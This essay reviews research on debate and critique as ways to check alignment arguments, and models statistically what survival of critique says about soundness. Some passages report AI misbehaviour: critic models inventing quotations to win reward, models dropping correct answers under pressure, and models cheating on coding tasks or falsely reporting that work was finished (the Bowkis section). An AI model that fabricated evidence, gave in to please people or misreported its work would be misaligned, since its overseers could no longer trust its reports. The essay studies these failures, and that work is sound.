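Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. Their critic, Bob, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. In outline:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer. Bob, the estimator, says how likely it is to be right, and Alice earns a small reward on average if Bob finds it likely.
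2. Alice breaks her argument into a few smaller claims, and Bob estimates their probabilities, including how they depend on each other.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
4. She breaks that claim down too, and Bob estimates the new pieces. Alice gains if these estimates show that the earlier one was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
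5. They continue, for higher stakes each time, until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into four ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one does, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each range a 75% chance of being free of factors. Alice picks a range and says that 75% is too low. She gains 0.25 if she is right, which happens three times out of four, and loses 0.75 if she is wrong, so on average she gains nothing. If the number really were prime, she would know that all four claims were true and would gain 0.25 every time.

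This gets harder as the number of necessary claims grows. With a hundred ranges, Bob could give each a 99% chance and still maintain that one of them contains a factor. An honest Alice could then gain only 0.01 by correcting him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most this probability of being wrong:

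$$
\rho \cdot \epsilon
$$

If an argument depends on every one of its $n$ subclaims, $\rho$ equals $n$. Arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence can have a lower $\rho$. For example, if two thirds of a large set of studies show that a drug works, the claim that most of them do has a $\rho$ of 4, no matter how many studies there are.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice is guaranteed a positive average reward if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim that comes up. The guaranteed minimum is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels in her argument, so it shrinks quickly for unstable arguments. They also prove that if Alice is dishonest, some Bob can keep her average reward low, even if her argument is unstable and neither of them can find the flaw. This Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice if she makes only a few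 claims at a time.

The protocol rejects correct arguments that are unstable. This errs on the side of caution, but it is a serious drawback for alignment arguments in which every premise is necessary. A safety case with 40 necessary premises would have a $\rho$ of 40, while one with several independent lines of evidence could have a much lower $\rho$.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a suitable critic, Bob, exists, but their procedure for constructing him needs the true answers, so nobody can run it and training would have to find him some other way. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as coauthors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. The protocol still relies on human judgment at the end, which is its weak point when people can't assess the premises.

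### What happened when researchers removed the rebuttals

Early experiments found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's accuracy on reading-comprehension questions, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI debaters and judges on harder tasks and measured separately what the critic and the rebuttals added.

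The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A strong model, the proposer, solved each problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, another copy of the strong model acted as critic and said whether it agreed with the solution. The proposer and critic then each made two speeches. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

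Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. A judge can't do well on it by approving everything. They tested five pairs of models, and also reviewed a selection of transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the claims for themselves:

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judges who checked, consultancy | Judges who checked, debate |
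|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Only the first three gains were statistically significant. The first figure depends partly on the prompt and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

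Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge working alone, and judges often summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. In every pair, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show what happens when a good critic is paired with a judge who doesn't check its claims.

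Where debate helped, it mostly reduced the share of wrong answers that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of correct answers they rejected hardly changed. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same benefit, so the gain didn't come just from using more computing power.

Elasky and colleagues then removed the rebuttals, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs that benefited, the judges gave the same verdict as in the full debate 94–99% of the time, with no measurable loss of accuracy, so nearly all the benefit came from the opening statement.

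This is good evidence against running long debates on code and puzzles. But a reply is most useful against a mistaken critique, and these critics seldom invented objections. When they erred, they usually accepted a wrong solution, which the proposer had no reason to dispute.

### When the critic bluffs

Replies did help in an experiment where critics bluffed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. The Google model learned to play both the author and the critic. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the solution was correct.

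With the normal judge, adding a reply from the author made no difference. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge's verdicts remained most reliable over training with a critique and a reply, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. The accuracy of the author's solutions followed the same order. When replies were allowed, the author trained under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the author trained under the normal judge without replies.

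The transcripts suggest a reason. Critics facing the weakened judge often made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem. An author can easily expose a fake quotation because the judge has the original text. When authors could reply, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics.

The reasoning in the replies was flawed. Authors used bold text and capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. In early trials without a word limit on critiques, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words, which made subtle errors harder to explain. An alignment objection may well need more than 150 words, but a scorer could still give both sides the same limit.

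### People learned more from debates than AI judges did

The judges in those two experiments were AI models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people and several models as judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, covering ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as "mirror life" and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three turns of up to 100 words each.

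The participants chose a statement before and after reading a debate. About half of them began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The main results for people were:

| What participants did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then the group voted | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

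The improvements in the three debate rows were statistically significant, but the decline with a single adviser was not. A typical reader of a debate still did only a little better than guessing, which would give 50%. The debate group also started about ten points below the adviser group. With roughly a hundred people per condition, the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

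Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy. In the groups that talked after reading a debate, 63.0% of participants were correct before the discussion and 62.2% after. Voting took fewer resources and seemed to work at least as well.

The models' results were mixed. Without instructions to hold any particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models started out much more accurate than the people, which left them less room to improve and more room to get worse.

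Discussion could also make a group of models less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, correct group decisions fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. A copy in the minority changed its decision 54% of the time, compared with 5% for a copy in the majority. But groups of seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. A panel of adjudicators should therefore vote before any discussion, and the scorer should keep those votes.

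Carro and colleagues found that a judge who reads an exchange between two advocates can become less accurate. They didn't vary the number of debate turns, so their results can't show whether the second and third turns helped.

### Authors who give in too easily

Models also have trouble in the author's role. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) asked two small models 327 questions with known answers, then challenged each answer with responses from 17 challengers, including some of the strongest models available. A good author should keep a correct answer when the challenger is wrong and change a wrong answer when the challenger is right.

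| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge | Reached the right answer after a correct challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B, before training | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, after training | 89.5% | 55.4% |

Before training, the models accepted most challenges, right or wrong. Gemma abandoned three quarters of its correct answers when a wrong challenger disputed them. Abbasloo and Cheng had three frontier models review 121 cases in which a model gave up a correct answer. The reviewers judged that the model had no valid reason to concede in any of them.

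Training the models to answer more accurately didn't fix this. Abbasloo and Cheng instead had each model answer a question, argue against its own answer, rule on that objection and answer again. They rewarded correct answers and correct rulings. The trained models' final answers were right more often, by 12.3 points for Qwen and 15.4 for Gemma. But the models also became more resistant to changing their answers, and failed to reach the right answer in nearly half the cases where the challenger had it.

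In a critique round, a concession is therefore weak evidence that the critic is right. If half of all challenges are correct, the challenger is right only about 64% of the time when the untrained Qwen model gives in (84.1 out of 84.1 + 46.7), and 55% of the time when the untrained Gemma model does. After training, both figures rise to about 83%.

Marro and colleagues' rule that a fix during the debate confirms the critique would therefore penalize authors who give in too easily. The adjudicator should rule on the critique itself even if the author concedes. The two models are much weaker than the models that write alignment arguments today, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to those models. But Abbasloo and Cheng cite earlier work in which stronger models were no less likely to abandon correct answers under sustained pressure.

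### Debates on questions without an agreed answer

All these experiments used questions with known answers. So did *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested claims about COVID-19 that the public disputed but experts had checked. It found that people judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, even if they began with strong opinions.

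Moral and other contested questions are closer to alignment arguments. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 such questions, most of them moral dilemmas. Each side spoke three times, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked a winner. The questions had no correct answers, so the researchers could measure what influenced the verdicts but not whether the debates made the judge more accurate.

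In one debate format, the second debater saw the first one's latest argument before responding and also had the final word. The second debater won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models. If critique rounds end with the author's reply, this advantage could raise survival even when the replies are weak. A scorer who let AI authors reply but not human ones would bias the comparison between them.

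The judge also picked the same side of a question in about 85% of debates on it, regardless of who was debating. Some positions may be easier to defend, but Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's existing opinions played a large part. If so, further rounds would usually leave the verdict unchanged.

Models also won more often when they defended positions they had favored beforehand. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it gave higher ratings for clarity and relevance to those defending positions the model had rejected. An adjudicator who rewards polish could therefore prefer an argument for a position its author rejects.

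### How many rounds to pay for

On this evidence, a scoring scheme should normally include one critique, one reply and one short response in which the critic addresses only what is new in the reply. This lets the author correct a misreading but gives the critic the advantage of the last word. The scorer should therefore give the author the last word in a random half of the rounds and check whether the order changes the survival rate.

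The adjudicator should rule once before the reply and again at the end and, if the rulings differ, name the sentence in the reply that caused the change. A reply that points to a qualification in the original text has answered the critique, but if it adds a new premise, the argument has changed and critics need a chance to attack the new version. That is the best reason for another full round. If the reply adds no new premise, the money would probably be better spent on another independent critic, because Elasky and colleagues found so little benefit in further speeches.

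Their result is much less certain to apply to alignment arguments. A judge can trace a program or test a rule on a puzzle, and debate helped only when judges made such checks. An adjudicator who can't check whether translation is simpler than simulation may have to rely on the critic's word, as judges did in the pairs that gained nothing from debate. Alignment critiques may also contain more misreadings than critiques of code, which would make the first reply more valuable than it was in that experiment.

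The weaknesses seem more likely than the gains to carry over to alignment arguments. Length, confidence and having the last word influenced judges in some of these experiments. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in subjects without checkable answers.

A scorer could decide how many rounds to use by running a fairly small experiment. It would need alignment arguments with planted flaws, versions of the same arguments without them, and a mix of good and mistaken critiques. Adjudicators would rule after the critique, after the reply and after each later exchange. The scorer could then stop adding exchanges once they no longer made the rulings more accurate.

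## What survival says about correctness

An argument that is undefeated after every critique and reply may be only slightly more likely to be sound, meaning free of fatal flaws, than it was before. Suppose 50 of 100 arguments are sound, and a single critic finds the fatal flaw in 30% of the flawed ones and never defeats a sound one. All 50 sound arguments survive, along with 35 flawed ones. The probability that a surviving argument is sound is then 50/85, or about 0.59, up from 0.5 before the critique.

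The same reasoning works for any set of critics. Let $p$ be the probability that an argument is sound before anyone attacks it, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $d$ the detection rate. A share $p(1-f)$ of all arguments are sound and survive, and a share $(1-p)(1-d)$ are flawed and survive anyway. So

$$
P(\text{sound} \mid \text{survival}) = \frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-d)}
$$

If five critics like the one above work independently, they all miss a given flaw with a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. This raises $d$ to 0.83 and the probability that a survivor is sound to 0.86.

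But critics in the same field tend to have the same blind spots. Suppose that nobody in the pool can see a fifth of the fatal flaws, and that each critic has a 30% chance of finding any of the others:

| Critics | All flaws visible | A fifth of flaws invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.83 |

About nine tenths of the flawed arguments that survive ten critics have a flaw that no critic in the pool can detect, so an eleventh critic of the same kind would add almost nothing.

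False alarms need not make survival weaker evidence that an argument is sound. In the first example, suppose worthless critiques also defeat 40% of all arguments, whether sound or flawed. Thirty of the 50 sound arguments now survive, along with 21 of the 35 flawed ones that the critic missed. The false alarms have eliminated 20 sound arguments, but the probability that a survivor is sound is still 0.59.

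Survival is a worse guide to correctness if the false alarms fall mostly on sound arguments, perhaps because the sound ones are unfamiliar and the flawed ones repeat what the adjudicator already believes. If worthless critiques defeat 40% of the sound arguments and none of the flawed ones, 30 sound and 35 flawed arguments survive. The probability that a survivor is sound is then 0.46, lower than before the critiques.

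The result also depends on $p$, and nobody knows what share of alignment arguments are sound. Survival multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by

$$
\frac{1-f}{1-d}
$$

For the five independent critics, this factor is about 6. A reader who started at even odds that the argument is sound should end up at 6 to 1, while one who thought only one such argument in ten was sound should end up at 6 to 9, a probability of 0.40. These readers can disagree about the argument even if they agree about the critics. A scorer can avoid that dispute by reporting the factor and letting readers supply their own $p$.

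### Popper and Mayo on passing a test

The philosopher Karl Popper held that an observation supports a theory only if it comes from a serious attempt to refute the theory. He called a theory that passes such tests *corroborated*. He thought corroboration could justify preferring one theory to another but didn't make a theory probable, so he would have rejected the formula above. His follower Alan Musgrave argued that if a hypothesis withstands our best efforts to refute it, we have a good reason to believe it, though not a reason for the hypothesis itself. Musgrave compared this with Pascal's wager, which offers a reason to believe in God but no evidence that God exists.

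The builder argues that training will probably produce an honest reporter, because an honest one is simpler than one that copies the viewer. Suppose three researchers attack this argument for a week and fail to defeat it. If they sincerely tried, Popper would count the argument as corroborated. But he also thought nobody could formalize the requirement of sincerity, so his account gives a scorer no way to tell whether the researchers' critique was good or poor.

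Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, objects that the "best tested" claim may be barely tested. It might be the first one anybody tested, or slightly better tested than its only rival. She argues that this label is no reason to believe a claim if the method would probably apply it even when the claim is false. The builder's argument could easily survive critique even if it is wrong, because a critic who never thinks of the mixed reporter, which is only sometimes honest, will miss the flaw every time, even when sincerely looking for it.

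Mayo's own standard, in *Severe Testing* (2025), is closer to the formula. She holds that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that probably would have found it false if, and only if, it is false. She calls this probability the test's *severity*, and sincere effort isn't enough to make it high. For a critique round, her standard means a high $d$ and a low $f$.

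Severity measures how well critics have probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Suppose someone is 99% sure of an argument and gives it to a critic who does nothing. The argument survives and the person is still 99% sure of it, even though it hasn't been tested.

Mayo also warns against comparing a claim with only one rival. Finding one white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it overwhelmingly favors "90% of swans are white" over that claim, but the true figure could still be 30%. Similarly, if the builder proved that training never produces a reporter that copies the viewer, that would rule out the best-known rival to the honest reporter, but the mixed reporter would still be possible.

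In statistics, researchers can often avoid this mistake because their model includes every value a quantity could take, such as every percentage of swans that could be white. But nobody has a list of all the reporters that training could produce, so researchers have to judge the severity of a critique round from evidence about the critics, such as how often they find planted flaws.

### When nobody can find an alternative

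Some philosophers think a failed search can be evidence even without such a list. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) discusses theories that physicists can't test with present technology, such as string theory. Physicists sometimes trust such a theory because they have looked hard for alternatives and found none. The paper proves that this failure raises the probability that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning it agrees with all past and future observations.

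The proof treats the failed search as evidence about how many alternatives exist. If there were many, scientists would probably have found one by now, so the failure suggests that there are few. And if there are few, the theory they already have is more likely to be right. The proof assumes that the failed search matters only as evidence about this number, and that the number is independent of how difficult the problem is. It works even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

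For example, suppose the builder has already ruled out the copier. Training could produce either no other dishonest reporters or four others, and the two cases are equally likely. If there are four, training is equally likely to produce any of them or the honest reporter. The probability of an honest reporter is therefore the average of 1 and 1/5, which is 0.6.

Now suppose critics search for other dishonest reporters. There is a 50% chance that the problem is easy enough for them to find any that exist, and a 50% chance that it is too hard for them to find even one. They find nothing. This eliminates one of the four possible cases, and the other three are equally likely:

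| Other dishonest reporters | Difficulty | Chance of an honest reporter |
|---|---|---|
| None | Easy | 1 |
| None | Too hard | 1 |
| Four | Too hard | 0.2 |

The average of the last column is 0.73, so the failed search is evidence for the builder, as the theorem predicts. But the problem is too hard in two of the three cases. The search has raised the probability that the critics aren't capable enough from 0.50 to 0.67, a larger increase than for the honest reporter.

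Dawid and colleagues agree that this difficulty weakens the argument. They suggest checking whether earlier theories from the same research program have repeatedly made successful predictions. If so, there probably weren't many alternatives to those theories, and the same may be true of the new one. The physicists who expected to find some version of the Higgs particle could rely on such a record. Dawid and colleagues note that the approach could in principle apply to philosophy, but that philosophical theories have no record of empirical tests with which to measure its strength.

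ARC eventually published a counterexample to every family of winning ideas for reporters in its contest, which suggests that a clever proposal in this area usually has an alternative that its builder missed. Someone reasoning from that record would give a new proposal a low $p$ and want a long, well-staffed search for counterexamples before treating survival as good evidence of correctness.

Critics of the theorem have mostly questioned its starting assumptions. Tushar Menon argued that the failed search matters only if one begins with implausibly tuned beliefs about how many alternatives there are. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that the required beliefs are plausible in a successful research field. This reply helps alignment research much less, because the field has few past successes of the right kind. *A note on "The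 no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a version of the theorem without assuming that difficulty and the number of alternatives are independent. They probably aren't independent for reporters, since a predictor with stranger concepts would allow more kinds of reporter and make them harder to imagine.

### Objections from people who never became critics

A search also depends on who takes part. Many people who would have made good philosophers chose other work, and some philosophers died young. Nathan Ballantyne built an argument on this, published as *Counterfactual philosophers* (2014). *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?* (Pigliucci, 2012) describes an earlier talk in which Ballantyne asked what would happen if a group of these missing philosophers examined your best argument for some view. He argued that they would very likely give you a reason to abandon it, and that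 knowing such a reason probably exists should make you less confident, even if you don't know what it is.

Even if the missing philosophers would also have thought of replies, you wouldn't know whether those replies were better than the objections. Knowing that they would use the same methods as you doesn't help, because people who share methods often disagree.

In terms of the formula, Ballantyne argues that existing critics cannot see a large share of the flaws. This seems even more plausible for alignment than for philosophy, because alignment is a small, young field whose critics have often read the same few arguments. An objection that would be obvious to an accountant or an evolutionary biologist may be missing only because nobody from those professions has looked.

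Jeremy Fantl (2020), in a review of Ballantyne's later book *Knowing Our Limits*, thinks a person can sometimes dismiss an objection they can't answer. If someone shows you a trick proof that 2 = 1 and you can't find the mistake, you should still believe that 2 is not 1, because your other evidence is so strong. He thinks the same may be true of some controversial beliefs.

Few alignment conclusions have that kind of support. The main reason to think that training will produce an honest reporter is the argument itself, so an unseen objection to it weakens the case more. Fantl's example also shows that a conclusion can remain very unlikely after its argument survives criticism. If a trick proof's conclusion had a one-in-a-million chance of being true, that chance would rise to only about six in a million after the proof survived five independent critics.

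Pigliucci's response to Ballantyne is roughly "so what?", because nobody can consult philosophers who don't exist and we have to rely on the ones who do. But a scorer can recruit critics from outside the usual pool. Suppose 40 arguments have survived the usual critics, and critics from other fields then defeat eight of them. If those eight rulings are right, at least a fifth of the 40 arguments were flawed.

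### A neutral audience and an able opponent

In *The Problem of Evil* (van Inwagen, 2005), the philosopher Peter van Inwagen describes a debate in which every objection would be raised. An atheist presents the argument from evil to an audience of agnostics, while a theist tries to stop her from convincing them. The argument concludes from the evil in the world that an all-powerful and morally perfect God doesn't exist. Everyone involved is highly intelligent, well informed and tireless, and the agnostics want to know the truth and don't care which side is right.

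Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, therefore counts an argument as successful if and only if a speaker in such a debate could use it to make the audience believe its conclusion. The debaters don't have to persuade each other, so an author can use a premise that the critic will never accept, as long as a neutral adjudicator might accept it. This rule suits critique rounds because critics and authors may have reputations to protect and seldom concede.

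The theist also has the easier task. He only has to tell a story in which God has a good reason for allowing evil, and get the agnostics to agree that it may well be true. He doesn't have to prove that God exists, or even know what God's reason would be. Van Inwagen compares this with defending a friend who left her small children alone at night. You might suggest that one of them fell ill and she had to go for help. You don't know that this happened, but it is a real possibility. A lawyer who suggests that his client's unknown identical twin committed the crime has also described a possibility, but one too remote to matter.

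A critic who proposes the mixed reporter is telling this kind of story. Under ARC's worst-case standard, the story would count even if it were as unlikely as the secret twin. But the builder claims only that an honest reporter is probable, so the adjudicator has to decide whether the mixed reporter is closer in likelihood to the sick child or the twin, and two careful adjudicators could easily disagree.

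Van Inwagen believes that no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion would pass his test. *Evil and Philosophical Failure* points out that this makes his verdict on the argument from evil less interesting, and suggests looking for a test that some arguments pass. Hanna traces part of the problem to an ambiguity about how much evidence the audience needs. Van Inwagen sometimes writes as if the speaker must establish her conclusion beyond reasonable doubt. Hanna prefers a weaker standard, such as showing that the conclusion is more likely than not, or substantially more likely. In his view, an argument can give people knowledge without ending disagreement.

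The choice of standard affects both $d$ and $f$. Suppose half of 100 arguments are sound. A strict adjudicator defeats 80% of the sound ones and 96% of the flawed ones, while a lenient adjudicator defeats 10% and 60%:

| | Sound survivors | Flawed survivors | Chance that a survivor is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Lenient | 45 | 20 | 0.69 |

Arguments that survive the strict standard are more likely to be sound, but the standard also rejects 40 sound arguments. It might be sensible for a safety case that has to justify deploying a dangerous system, though it would be a bad way to find promising ideas.

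In van Inwagen's debate, $d$ is close to 1 by design. The opponent is as able as anyone could be and has unlimited time, so he would raise every objection that Ballantyne's missing philosophers would have raised. Real critics miss some objections, and how many they miss is unknown and may depend on who wrote the argument.

### Why the same critics may miss more in AI work

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that reviewers will find errors harder to spot in AI-generated alignment research than in human research. They don't assume the AI is trying to sabotage anything. Their main reason is that developers train models on human approval. When people can't reliably judge a kind of work, this training rewards research that looks right to them, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones they don't notice.

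A simple example shows what this does to $d$. Suppose a critic finds half of all easy flaws and a tenth of all hard ones, and that flawed human arguments contain the two kinds equally often. An AI trained on the critics' approval has very few easy flaws left. But the training could have achieved this by fixing them or by replacing them with hard ones. For 100 arguments of each type, one critic and no false alarms, the results would be:

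| | Human | AI, easy flaws fixed | AI, easy flaws replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| One easy flaw | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| One hard flaw | 25 | 25 | 45 |
| Detection rate | 30% | 17% | 14% |
| Survivors | 85 | 95 | 93 |
| Chance that a survivor is sound | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The critic is the same in every column, but $d$ falls by about half in both AI columns. If the training fixed the easy flaws, the AI's surviving arguments are more trustworthy than the human ones despite the lower $d$, because more of its arguments were sound to begin with. But they are less trustworthy if the training only replaced the easy flaws with hard ones. The scorer would count 95 survivors in one case and 93 in the other, a difference hardly large enough to distinguish them.

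Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make *alien mistakes*, which people wouldn't make and so don't look for. In their example, an AI writes a test for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the file name, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who knew about this mistake could fix it in seconds. But critics learn where to look mainly from human errors, and that experience may not help them find an AI's.

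Some AI arguments may use concepts that no person can follow. A human critic's detection rate for flaws in those arguments could be close to zero, and a human adjudicator couldn't rule on an AI critic's objections to them.

Errors can also be correlated across many pieces of work, because copies of one model share their training. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all support the conclusion that a new model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper's argument has survived five independent critics and has an 86% chance of being sound. If the ten were independent, the chance that all of them were flawed would be less than one in a hundred million. But if the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are flawed is at least 10%, and scoring each argument separately wouldn't reveal this.

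The case for lower detection rates is itself a conceptual argument, and the evidence in the paper supports only parts of it. For example, the paper cites results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. These figures show that models sometimes try to make failed work look successful, but not that reviewers are fooled. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, though they expect this to change as tasks become harder to check.

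Still, the part about training on approval seems hard to avoid. Any author, human or AI, who learns from critics will stop making the mistakes those critics catch, but a model can go through far more rounds of feedback than a person can.

### What AI critics might see

If AI authors make mistakes that people don't look for, AI critics may look for them. Bowkis and colleagues warn that models can recognize who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a model could also recognize a test from clues that no human reviewer would check. An AI critic might notice those clues. There is some evidence from easier tasks that AI critics catch errors people miss, since CriticGPT found far more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. In a sense, AI critics could supply some of the objections that Ballantyne's missing philosophers never raised.

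How much AI critics would add depends on how far their blind spots differ from ours. Suppose people can never see a fifth of the fatal flaws in a set of arguments. If $p$ is 0.5, no number of human critics can raise the probability that a surviving argument is sound above 0.83. Adding AI critics that can see half of those hidden flaws would raise the limit to 0.91, but if they can see only a tenth, it would rise to just 0.85.

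The higher figure may be realistic for a human-written argument, but that seems less likely for an AI-written one, especially if the critic is a similar model with the same blind spots.

Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment is too limited for adversarial review by people to be enough. They see more promise in methods such as debate, but note that some of the smaller questions these methods produce will still require judgments on which experts disagree. They also propose an experiment that could help settle the matter, in which one team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another would try to find them with AI assistance.

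A scorer could extend this by testing human critics, AI critics and mixed teams on both human-written and AI-written flaws. If the mixed teams found AI-written flaws as often as human-written ones, that would remove most of the worry about $d$, at least for flaws like those in the test. An AI told to hide errors may choose different ones from an AI that has learned to please reviewers, so the test should also include errors that AIs made without being told to.

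### How high the detection rate has to be

Whether survival shows that an argument is correct or only that its critics were weak is therefore mostly a question about $d$. Rearranging the formula gives the detection rate that a scorer needs. With a $p$ of 0.5 and no false alarms, the requirements are:

| Desired chance that a survivor is sound | Detection rate needed | Critics needed, all flaws visible | Critics needed, a fifth of flaws invisible |
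|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 75% | 4 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 89% | 7 | Impossible |
| 0.95 | 95% | 9 | Impossible |
| 0.99 | 99% | 13 | Impossible |

Each critic again has a 30% chance of finding each flaw it can see. Running four critics would be practical for most arguments. But to be 90% sure that a surviving argument is correct, a scorer would have to know that the pool can see almost every flaw, and using many critics can't establish that.

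Researchers have measured detection rates from about 20% to 85% on other tasks. If an argument starts with even odds of being sound, surviving critics at the bottom of that range would raise its chance to about 56%, and surviving critics at the top would raise it to about 87%. Until someone measures $d$ on alignment arguments, a scorer who reports only that an argument survived can't tell readers which figure is closer to the truth.

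## How unequal critique effort distorts comparisons

Suppose a scorer compares 100 human arguments with 100 AI-assisted ones, and 40 in each group have a fatal flaw. Each critic independently has a 30% chance of finding a given flaw and never defeats a sound argument. The scorer distrusts AI and assigns six critics to each AI-assisted argument but only two to each human one. Two critics both miss a flaw 49% of the time, so about 20 flawed human arguments survive along with the 60 sound ones, for a survival rate of 80%. Six critics all miss a flaw only 12% of the time, so the AI-assisted group's survival rate is 65%. The human group scores 15 points higher even though the two groups are equally sound.

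Giving each group the same total effort can cause the opposite error. Suppose critics write 60 critiques for each group, but there are 20 human arguments and 60 AI-assisted ones. Each human argument then gets three critiques, while each AI-assisted argument gets one. The survival rate is 74% for the human group and 88% for the AI-assisted group, although 40% of the arguments in each group are still flawed.

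| | Critics per argument | Survival | Chance that a survivor is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case, human | 2 | 80% | 75% |
| First case, AI-assisted | 6 | 65% | 93% |
| Second case, human | 3 | 74% | 81% |
| Second case, AI-assisted | 1 | 88% | 68% |

In both cases, the arguments that survive are more trustworthy in the group with the lower score. Unequal effort can also hide a real difference in quality. If only 30 of the AI-assisted arguments in the first case were flawed, that group would score 74%, still below the human group, which has more flawed arguments.

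If a share $q$ of the arguments in both groups are flawed, each critic finds a flaw with probability $c$, and the groups get $n_1$ and $n_2$ critics per argument, the false gap between their scores is

$$
q\left[(1-c)^{n_1} - (1-c)^{n_2}\right]
$$

This gap can never exceed $q$, or 40 points in the example. But the formula holds only if critics never defeat a sound argument. If each critic in the first case also had a 5% chance of defeating any argument with a mistaken critique, survival would be 72% for the human group and 48% for the AI-assisted one. The gap would grow from 15 points to 24 because more critics produce more mistaken critiques.

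Medical researchers call a similar problem *differential verification bias*. They measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a better test, the reference standard, and the bias can arise when patients with different results on the first test get different reference standards. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of lung scans for detecting blood clots. Of 131 patients whose scans looked normal or nearly normal, only 57 had angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether any sign of a clot appeared later. A small clot could dissolve unnoticed, and the patient would then count as healthy, just as a flawed argument counts as a survivor if its only critic misses the flaw.

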